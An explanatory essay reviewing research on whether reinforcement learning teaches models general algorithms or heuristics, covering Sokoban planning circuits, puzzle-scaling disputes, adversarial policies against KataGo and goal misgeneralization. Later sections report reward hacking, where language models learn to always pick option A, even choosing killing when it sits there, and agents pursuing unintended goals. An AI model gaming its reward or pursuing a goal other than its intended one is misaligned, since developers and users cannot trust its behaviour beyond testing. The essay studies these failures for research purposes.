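Sometimes RL improves a model's score without teaching it anything about the problems. Earlier researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on standard benchmarks even when the reward was random, depended only on format or favoured wrong answers. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute much of this improvement to memorized answers. Tu and colleagues had already found signs that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's pre-training data included MATH-500 problems.

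Yan and colleagues tracked the probabilities the model assigned to text during training with incorrect rewards. The correct answers to MATH-500 problems became more probable, while the full text of the problems and answers became less probable. In Llama and OLMo models, which showed no sign of having memorized the problems, both became less probable. The first pattern fits a model that is getting better at recalling particular answers but worse at modelling text in general.

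They then looked for the parts of the network responsible. They selected questions that the model had answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, and restored the original feed-forward weights in layers 18 to 20. Accuracy on the selected MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The same change did not affect accuracy on LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark that the model was unlikely to have memorized.

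The selection of questions weakens this result. The original model should have failed all of them, but it got 78% right in this test. Many had probably changed from wrong to right partly by chance, rather than because training had unlocked a memorized answer. Even so, the change to layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 percentage points that training had added.

Yan and colleagues ran a more selective test that gives better evidence. They built a probe to detect prompts that seemed to trigger recall, and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only when the probe responded. It responded to 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right, and weakening the neurons made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again. The probe didn't respond to any of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME or 100 from LiveMathBench. Recall through these neurons therefore explains some of the new correct answers.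 The other 109 stayed correct, so they must have come from other parts of the network or from real problem-solving.

These experiments show that benchmark scores can rise after RL through recall, without the model learning an algorithm or a heuristic for the problems. The experiments used misleading or uninformative rewards, so they don't show what an accurate reward would select.

### How a network plans in Sokoban

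Networks that learn a game from scratch have no memorized text to recall. The best-understood of these networks plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player must push every box onto a target in a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The usual training reward is slightly more informative than a pure outcome reward because it also gives credit for each box that reaches a target. But it contains no instructions on how to plan, and the network has no built-in simulator or search procedure.

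The network stores a set of numbers for each square of the grid and updates them nine times before each move by running through its three layers three times. Each update combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbours, using the same weights for every square.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the player would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes were given only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for that square, but they did far better than probes that were given the contents of the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The network thus represents a plan as a map of future pushes.

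Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, showed that the plan can be read without probes. They studied a similar network introduced in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Its three layers store 96 numbers, called channels, for each square, and each channel has its own role across the whole board. Of these channels, 59 carry information about future paths. One, for example, is active on squares from which the player will push a box to the right.

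The weights that connect these channels extend the plan one square at a time. Suppose a box is in the second column of an empty row and its target is in the fifth. The box must be pushed right from columns 2, 3 and 4. The channel for pushing right first becomes active at column 2, where the box starts, and at column 4, next to the target. The weights then extend the path forwards from the box and backwards from the target until the two parts meet at column 3. Other weights allow the path to turn, but they are weaker, so the network tends to extend the path straight until something blocks it.

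The network can also abandon a bad path. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The weights that extend a path also carry these negative values back along it, which erases the last few steps and lets an alternative develop. When two paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other. In examples from Bush and colleagues, the network first plans an obvious route, then replaces it with a longer one that works.

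### Changing the plan

Interventions show that the network acts on these plans. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The network normally chose the short route. They then changed the network's activity on a few squares to discourage the short route and encourage the first step of the long one. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route after these changes and after random changes of similar size.

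| Layer changed | Player's path | Random change | Box's route | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Success rates for random changes varied widely, but the intended changes succeeded more often in every layer. Since the researchers specified only the start of the long route, the network must have computed the rest.

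Taufeeque and colleagues tested the path channels by erasing what they had stored from earlier moves. Erasing all 59 cut the network's solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

### More time and larger levels

Extra computing time helps the network somewhat. When researchers delayed its first move, its plans became more accurate with each update. Showing it the opening position ten times before it could act raised its solve rate by 4.7%. This benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps, then grew on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network had learned to solve those without extra time.

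A general algorithm, such as trying every sequence of moves, should solve every solvable level given enough time, although it could take impossibly long. The network's modest improvement suggests that its search is more limited. It develops a few promising paths, is biased toward straight lines and keeps whichever path is most active. These are heuristics, even though the network uses them within a systematic planning process.

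Taufeeque and colleagues tried the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, on a 40-by-40 level. They got it to solve the level by making the weights that extend paths 1.4 times stronger, which kept long paths from fading. They didn't have to change anything else about the planning method. The trained weights thus contained a rule that could work on a much larger level, but its strength was tuned to the distances in training. They showed this on only one level, and they needed to understand the network before they could repair it.

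The commenter on the OthelloGPT post suggested looking for a short description that generates a network's many local rules. The Sokoban network has one, since a few patterns of weights generate the path-building rules for every square. But the network's design guarantees part of this, because it uses the same weights for every square. Training on reward selected the rule, while the design ensured that it applied everywhere. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar weights in four other networks they trained separately, so the rule wasn't an accident of one training run. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different kind of network.

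### Circular groups in Go

The board game Go offers a way to test whether a very strong player must have learned a general algorithm. Players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself and searches ahead before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well by ordinary standards.

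The opponent lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds that ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe and fails to defend it until it is too late. The same strategy worked against other strong Go programs, and skilled human players learned to use it without help from a computer. Giving KataGo more time to search made the attack less effective but didn't eliminate it.

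A likely cause is how the network estimates whether a group is safe. A program can count the empty points around a group of any shape exactly by going from stone to stone and marking each one it has visited. A network that passes information between neighbouring stones without tracking where it came from could do well on ordinary groups. On a ring, though, the information can travel all the way round and be counted twice, making the group seem safer than it is. Researchers have not confirmed this explanation, but it would explain why the errors involve rings in particular. Strong players rarely create such rings, so KataGo would have gained little in self-play from learning a method that handles them.

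In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs and trained a new attacker against each repaired program.

| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on positions built to show the weakness | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| Replacing the network with a vision transformer | 78% |

Some of the repairs protected the program from earlier attacks, but none withstood the new ones. The vision transformer also failed, even though it doesn't rely on passing information between neighbouring points, which suggests that the original network's design is not the whole cause. Most of the successful new attacks still used rings, in different arrangements. The programs had apparently learned from the extra training to handle the rings they had seen, but not to judge rings in general.

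## What do unfamiliar puzzles and problems show?

KataGo plays Go better than any human, yet it misjudges circular groups, which strong players rarely create. Researchers have looked for similar weaknesses in language models by enlarging well-known puzzles, changing the rules of a game, or testing a model on subjects not covered in its RL training. These tests reveal less about a model's method than studying its internals would, but they also work on commercial models whose weights are secret.

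### Four puzzles that grow

In the most disputed of these tests, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, *The Illusion of Thinking*, 2025).

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
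| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, only sliding or jumping forward | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs and a two-person boat |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack | Depends on the pattern |

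The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all from early 2025. They had to list every move, and a program checked each one. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

On small puzzles, Claude and DeepSeek did at least as well without extended reasoning. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero with or without reasoning. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point they started to write less reasoning, even though they were mostly well below the token limit.

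Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution method in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, so the models only had to follow it. Accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. If the models had failed because they couldn't find a method, providing one should have helped.

Random slips at a constant rate don't explain the pattern either. Claude's first wrong move on eight disks typically came around move 40. An error rate that high would ruin about half of five-disk solutions, which take 31 moves, but Claude solved five disks almost every time. A model that ran the same procedure at every size should also get about equally far each time, but Claude made more than 100 correct moves on ten disks and went wrong before move 50 on twelve disks.

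The oddest result was in River Crossing. Claude failed the version with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and typically went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models may have seen few examples of larger crossings because they are rare on the web. But the two puzzles also require different amounts of searching. In Tower of Hanoi, a simple rule determines each move, so someone who knows it never has to search. River Crossing has no such well-known rule, and most boatloads lead to a forbidden grouping or a dead end.

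### Did the models run out of room?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), an early reply, argues that the collapse reflects how Apple set up the test, partly because long solutions don't fit within the models' output limits. It is a short comment, and Lawsen says the AI model Claude Opus did most of the writing.

At about ten tokens per move, a full solution takes about 2,600 tokens for eight disks, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13, so only the 13-disk solution exceeds the limit of 64,000. An earlier version of Lawsen's comment put the maximum at seven or eight disks because it assumed that models rewrite the whole list of moves at every step. After readers objected, Lawsen corrected this and acknowledged that the collapse comes well before the limit. In the revised comment, he argues that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping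 "to avoid making this too long".

These lists contained illegal moves long before the end, which counts against this explanation. If a model had only stopped early, its moves up to that point would have been correct. Shojaee and colleagues make this point in a revised version of their paper, which also drops the tests with more than 12 disks. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens. Its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks, slightly earlier than with randomness, so unlucky choices weren't the cause.

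### Impossible crossings

Lawsen's other main objection was correct. Apple's test included puzzles with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since restricted their analysis to five pairs or fewer. They argue that their conclusion stands because the models had already failed at three pairs.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable crossings. The model had little trouble with two-person boats, which can get at most three pairs across. The 11-move failure was therefore probably a weakness of particular models rather than of reasoning models in general. Gemini also reliably took 100 pairs across in a four-person boat, which required up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs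 and a three-person boat.

Large crossings are easy with four seats because a short loop solves them. If every actor stays with their own agent, no grouping is forbidden. Two pairs can cross, one pair can bring the boat back, and the next pair can join them. Repeating this takes 100 pairs across in 197 trips, and the solver only has to track who is still waiting. With five pairs and three seats, two pairs don't fit in the boat, so the loop is impossible and the model has to find one of very few valid plans.

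If Gemini used this loop, it had a general but very simple algorithm for four-person boats. Its failures with five pairs show that it had no reliable method for River Crossing as a whole. Apple measured difficulty by the number of pairs, and both results would look confusing on a graph of accuracy against that number.

### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Most of the programs were correct, and each took fewer than 5,000 tokens. There were too few trials to estimate a precise success rate, but the result is easy to believe because the standard program is only a few lines long. To move a stack, it moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the rest on top of it, using the same procedure for the smaller stacks.

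Such a program is a general algorithm, so in one sense these models had a method for solving Tower of Hanoi at any size. But Shojaee and colleagues reply that standard solutions probably appear in the training data, and a model can reproduce a program from that data without having worked out the method. The program would then reflect pre-training and wouldn't be evidence of what the model learned from the reward.

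The two findings are compatible because a model can write down a correct algorithm but still make mistakes when it carries out hundreds of steps itself. That weakness hardly matters to a user who can run the program. To test whether a model can derive a program, researchers need a problem without a published solution, such as the puzzles in an invented programming language that Sun and colleagues used.

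### One move at a time

Another way to remove the output limit is to ask for only a few moves at a time. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the current position in Tower of Hanoi, asked for the next few moves, and started the next request from the resulting position. They made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled with as few as four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without making progress.

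*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) had models move the disks with a software tool that blocked illegal moves. The tool reported the new position after each move, so the models didn't have to remember where the disks were. Their performance still collapsed, and at smaller puzzle sizes than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often got stuck in loops. When a model returned to an earlier position, it tended to repeat the moves it had made there, even though it could see its full history.

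A general algorithm for Tower of Hanoi would also make the same move every time from a given position, but it would never return to a position it had already visited. The looping models seem to have had fixed preferences that happened to solve small puzzles but led to loops on larger ones, which is how a collection of heuristics would behave.

However, these tests may be harder than they look, because a model that starts from a position in the middle has to work out which part of the plan comes next. If it has made a poor move, the position may not appear in any textbook solution. A model that writes a complete solution can instead follow the standard sequence from the start, which it has probably seen many times. Su and colleagues also ran each condition only once, and the models that used the tool were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 without extended reasoning, so their result provides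 little evidence about what RL adds.

### Nine puzzles and newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Each puzzle had five or six levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, and both did well on River Crossing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model Apple had also tested, often failed from the second level up.

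Even the best models had uneven results. GPT-5 Pro did best overall but failed the fourth level of Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, but it failed early on several other puzzles. Nearly every model failed every Sudoku. Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models rely on brittle heuristics specific to each kind of puzzle. But the researchers seem to have recorded only one result per model at each level, so some of the unevenness could be luck.

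They also argue that a model running a real algorithm should get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse is evidence of heuristics. This doesn't hold for Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that followed the right algorithm but averaged one mistake per 1,000 moves would solve 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. A sudden collapse therefore proves little by itself, in this study or in Apple's. The position of the first error is more informative because it can show whether each move becomes less reliable as the puzzle grows.

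### Changing the rules

Making a puzzle larger doesn't change its rules, but *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on rules that changed after training. In one task, a model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt explained the new values.

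For example, the training rule counts a king as 10, so a king, a 9, a 3 and a 2 can make 10 + 9 + 3 + 2 = 24. The new rule counts the king as 13, so the same sum gives 27, but (13 − 9) × 3 × 2 = 24 works. A model that had memorized solutions for particular hands would fail, whereas one that searched for a combination would only need to start from different numbers.

The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. During training, the model chose its moves from compass directions such as "north", but in the test it had to choose from relative directions such as "left".

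Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to answer in the right format. They then trained one version further by imitation and another by RL with an outcome reward. They let the RL version revise its answers after feedback from the checker. The table shows results under the changed rules, with navigation scored by the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Before further training | After RL | After imitation |
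|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation from text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation from images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

RL improved every score, while imitation training lowered them all. On navigation, the imitation model probably kept giving compass directions, which the new rules didn't allow. If so, it had learned a habit that fits only the training format.

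The paper's title still overstates the card results. After RL, the model failed about 85% of hands under the new rule. A program that tried every combination would solve every hand that has a solution, whatever values the cards had. Some of what the model learned through RL still worked under the new rule, but it was far from a general algorithm for the game.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes narrowing the generalization gap between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL by filtering the examples that a model imitates. If filtering works, imitation doesn't have to produce narrow habits, and RL's advantage comes partly from which problems and solutions the model learns from.

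More recent models also have trouble applying unfamiliar rules consistently. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested three models in five trials each. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three, GPT-5.5 passed two and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed one. Five trials are too few to rank the models, but each model passed at least once, so the failures don't show that the task was beyond them.

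### Changing the subject

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL on one subject helps with others in *Breaking Barriers*. They compared each of 18 RL-trained models with the model it was trained from, using 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects covered by RL and fell by 3.2 points in the rest.

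Individual models differ widely from these averages. DeepScaleR-1.5B, which was trained with RL only on mathematics, gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 points elsewhere. A 7-billion-parameter coding model gained 30 points in its training subject and lost 23 in others. Hu and colleagues argue that overfitting to a large training set can't explain this loss, because the model had trained on very little outside data.

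The 18 models differed in many ways besides the subjects they were trained on, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They used GRPO to train three copies of one small model on 40,000 problems each. The first copy trained on mathematics, the second on programming, and the third on questions from other fields that require specialist knowledge.

Training on mathematics helped with programming and vice versa, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on questions from these specialist fields transferred poorly between them, but it did help with mathematics and programming. This may be because the small model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so almost any further RL might have made its existing mathematical skills more reliable. The overall pattern held when the researchers changed the RL method, trained for longer or started from a Llama model.

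A model can learn general algorithms and still transfer poorly between subjects. A perfect method for multiplication, for example, would work on numbers of any length but wouldn't help with interpreting a contract. Poor transfer is evidence against the broader claim that rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming teaches a model to reason about any subject. The transfer between those two subjects may come from habits that help in both, such as working in explicit steps and checking results.

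### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

By late 2026, the leading models rarely failed simple questions, so researchers had to look for inconsistency instead. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, within which details such as names or layout change but the skill and difficulty are meant to stay the same.

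The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter score counts a family of four questions only if the model answers every question correctly on all four tries. The same five models averaged 86% on this score, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

The lower figure is partly due to requiring all 16 answers to be correct. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The models did much better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. About half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions it got right only sometimes.

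However, the errors did not cluster much within families. In most families where a leading model erred, it erred on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tended to fail on the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 wrong answers.

A general algorithm shouldn't fail because a detail of the problem has changed, so a model that solves three versions every time and fails the fourth seems to depend on something specific to each version. But often the model fails because it misperceives the image, not because it reasons badly. About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, for example by miscounting overlapping objects. Even a correct counting procedure gives the wrong total if the model can't tell the objects apart.

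On questions about mathematics and following exact procedures, which were mostly in text, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98% for whole families. More written reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on these questions from 55% at low reasoning effort to 98% at high effort, but raised its score on image questions only from 67% to 70%. This fits the idea that models carry out procedures mainly in their written steps. The questions are short, though, so they can't show whether the same procedures would work on long problems.

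In about 8% of wrong answers, the models gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle after someone had changed a crucial detail, or accepted a false premise in the question. This habit looks much more like a heuristic. Recognizing a riddle and recalling its answer works nearly every time, because people rarely change the details. KataGo's judgement of groups was similarly reliable until an opponent built a position where it failed.

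Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model from earlier in 2026 had got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. Individual people answered the original question in each family correctly 91% of the time, less often than the best models did on a single try. Nobody measured how people would do on 16 answers in a row.

### Problems nobody had solved

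The same generation of AI has also solved problems whose answers didn't exist in any training data. Kelly and colleagues contrast the failures on easy questions with two results from 2026. One is formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The other is a formalization in Lean of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

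Models also improved quickly on hard questions with known answers. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 100 workshop questions, 20 times each. The model solved 44 of them at least once, but only 15% of its attempts were right. In September 2026, four months after the workshop, GPT-6 Astra had one attempt at each question and got 91 right, including at least seven that no model had solved in the first two rounds of testing.

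A model can't recall the proof of an open problem, so these mathematical results rule out the simplest form of the memorization argument. They show much less about which procedures the models learned or how much of the success came from RL, because a system can combine a trained model with human guidance, a huge number of attempts and a program that checks proofs. With enough attempts, even a method that rarely works will produce a proof, and the checker will identify it. The strict score in *Humanity's First Exam* instead requires all 16 attempts to succeed.

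A general algorithm is also of little use for finding proofs. Listing every possible sequence of logical steps and checking each in turn would eventually find any proof that exists, but for a long proof this would take far longer than the age of the universe. A system that proves a hard theorem in a reasonable time must be good at guessing which steps are worth trying, and those guesses can be wrong. It may still use general algorithms for parts of the work, such as algebra. The proof checker is certainly a general algorithm, because it correctly accepts or rejects proofs of any length. The rest of the system can therefore rely on heuristics without the system accepting a wrong proof.

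## Why does the answer matter for predicting behaviour in new situations?

Most uses of AI have no equivalent of a proof checker, which catches a wrong proof no matter how the prover found it. Developers must therefore use a limited set of tests to predict how a model will behave in situations they never tested. How well they can do this depends partly on whether the model runs a general algorithm or relies on heuristics.

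### What each hypothesis predicts

If a model runs a general algorithm, someone who knows the algorithm can predict when the model will fail. The model may run out of tokens, misread its input or make a random error. Details that the algorithm ignores, such as the names in a word problem, should make no difference.

If a model relies on heuristics, its failures should be patchy. It may solve one problem but fail another that needs exactly the same steps, because only the first looks like its training examples. Changing an irrelevant detail can make the model consistently fail a kind of problem it had consistently solved, yet it can still solve a much larger problem that fits its heuristics.

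| Test | General algorithm | Heuristics |
|---|---|---|
| Longer problems | Accuracy falls as the error rate per step implies | Accuracy drops once problems leave the familiar range |
| Irrelevant details changed | Same result, apart from random slips | Some versions always succeed and others always fail |
| Restart from a correct halfway point | The model continues correctly | The model may fail at once |
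| Success on many varied problems | Good evidence about untried problems | Evidence only about similar problems |

A model may fit neither column because it knows a general method but uses a heuristic to decide when to apply it. This could explain why Pang and Wang's model dropped a working strategy on harder problems. Such a model's failures would depend on what triggers that decision.

### What 1,000 clean tests can show

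Suppose a model passes all of 1,000 randomly chosen tests. If its true failure rate were 0.3%, this would happen only about 5% of the time, because 0.997 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.05. An evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

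The bound holds only for cases drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Suppose the model always fails on a type of problem that makes up one in 10,000 of the cases the evaluator draws from. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 tests includes it. If that type makes up 10% of the cases in real use, the model will fail at least 10% of the time, even if it passed every test. An opponent can also produce the rare case on purpose, as KataGo's attackers did with circular groups.

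Test results support a wider conclusion if the model uses a general algorithm. Suppose the 1,000 tests were additions of 50-digit numbers, and they show that the model fails on at most about 0.3% of such additions. If the model adds column by column, with the same error rate in every column, it should fail on at most about 3% of 500-digit additions, which have ten times as many columns. If it instead relies on patterns specific to numbers of about 50 digits, the tests put no limit on its failure rate at 500 digits. The test results are the same in both cases, so any extra confidence about 500-digit additions has to come from evidence about the model's method.

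### Keeping the skill but not the aim

A system can also keep its skill in a new situation but use it for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. The researchers used RL to train agents (programs that choose actions) on simple video games that generate new levels automatically.

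In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Its skill carried over to new levels, but its aim didn't match the reward, because going right had worked as well as seeking the coin on every training level.

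The researchers then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level, and it did so all 114 times it got there. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall. The critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin, even though both were trained on the same reward.

In a maze game, an agent was trained with a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although the reward had never favoured colour over shape. In another game, an agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to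 collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent missed the coin far less often in the test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training levels with high regret also helps. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that runs past the coin has high regret on levels where the coin is elsewhere, so this method selects those levels for training.

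Langosco and colleagues wanted to distinguish agents that competently pursue the wrong goal from agents that lack the skill to act well. They compared two explanations of an agent's path through a grid: that it was heading for a particular square, or that it was following a fixed rule for moving, without a goal. For an agent that always went to the goal's old location, they calculated a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 7%. The calculation soon becomes impractical for larger systems, partly because it requires a list of possible goals and a probability for each.

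This test is based only on behaviour, and so is the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The definition requires only that the system could achieve the intended goal in the new situation but behaves consistently with a different one. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally.

Later work suggests that these unintended aims are often consistent. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they scored every object based on the agent's choices in three quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Training did not require this consistency, since the agents in this analysis had only seen one object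 at a time.

The agents' training history also affected their preferences. Preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. But their agents generally preferred shape to colour, whereas the agent in the earlier maze game preferred colour. Nobody can yet state a general rule for which feature an agent will learn to prefer.

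### The coin experiment with language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) ran a similar experiment on language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions, always put the right answer at option A, and trained models with GRPO. Only right answers were rewarded, but a model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by always picking A. On 135 new problems with the right answers in random positions, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and its share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%. Larger Qwen models mostly avoided this shift.

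Some of the models could still do the mathematics, although their accuracy alone would suggest that they had lost the ability. In one response, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, but then chose option A instead of D, the option that matched its answer. Another language model, acting as judge, found that 66% of this model's test answers combined sound reasoning with a wrong choice. Under a stricter check, which looked only for the right final number in the reasoning, the figure was 19%.

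The habit also spread to unrelated questions. The researchers had Qwen2.5-1.5B choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A, but never when it was option B. An evaluator who saw only the first version might conclude that the model had learned a violent goal, but swapping the options shows that it was following a rule about position. After 200 more updates with shuffled answers, it still chose killing 70% of the time when that was option A.

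RL can also select between whole patterns of behaviour that a model already has. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Gemma model to play two roles. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. The model initially played each role about half the time. After RL on questions labelled A, it almost always answered as Alice. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. This drop occurred because RL had selected the role that refuses B questions, not because the model had lost the ability to answer them.

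Barzdukas and colleagues also analysed a mathematical model in which RL changes only how often a system uses each of several fixed policies. Each policy i has a score ηᵢ, and its share wᵢ is proportional to e raised to the power ηᵢ. Training changes the score at the rate

wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the policy's average reward and r̄ is the average over the whole mixture. Policies that earn less than the maximum die out. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead, because its larger share makes its score rise faster.

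The effect can be large. Suppose a system starts out using a heuristic in 20% of attempts and a general algorithm in 10%, and both always earn the reward in training, while the other 70% of attempts never do. In this model, by the time the failing share has dropped to 1%, the heuristic has about 92% and the general algorithm about 7%. The heuristic ends up with the larger share only because the system already used it more. Training a real network also changes the policies themselves, so these figures are only an illustration.

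### One objective or many drives

Researchers disagree about what kind of mechanism would produce an unintended aim. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training may produce a network that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it, and they call a learned optimizer a mesa-optimizer.

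A trained model's objective can differ from the training reward. Suppose an agent is rewarded for reaching a door, and every door in training happens to be red. An objective of reaching red things would work just as well in training. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it might use its planning skill to reach the red objects instead of the doors.

Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selects for genetic fitness. Plants mostly carry out heuristics that evolution has selected. Humans can plan, so they also do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers. But they plan for their own goals, and some decide not to have children. A selection process can therefore produce planners whose goals differ from what it selects for, though Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison only as an evocative analogy.

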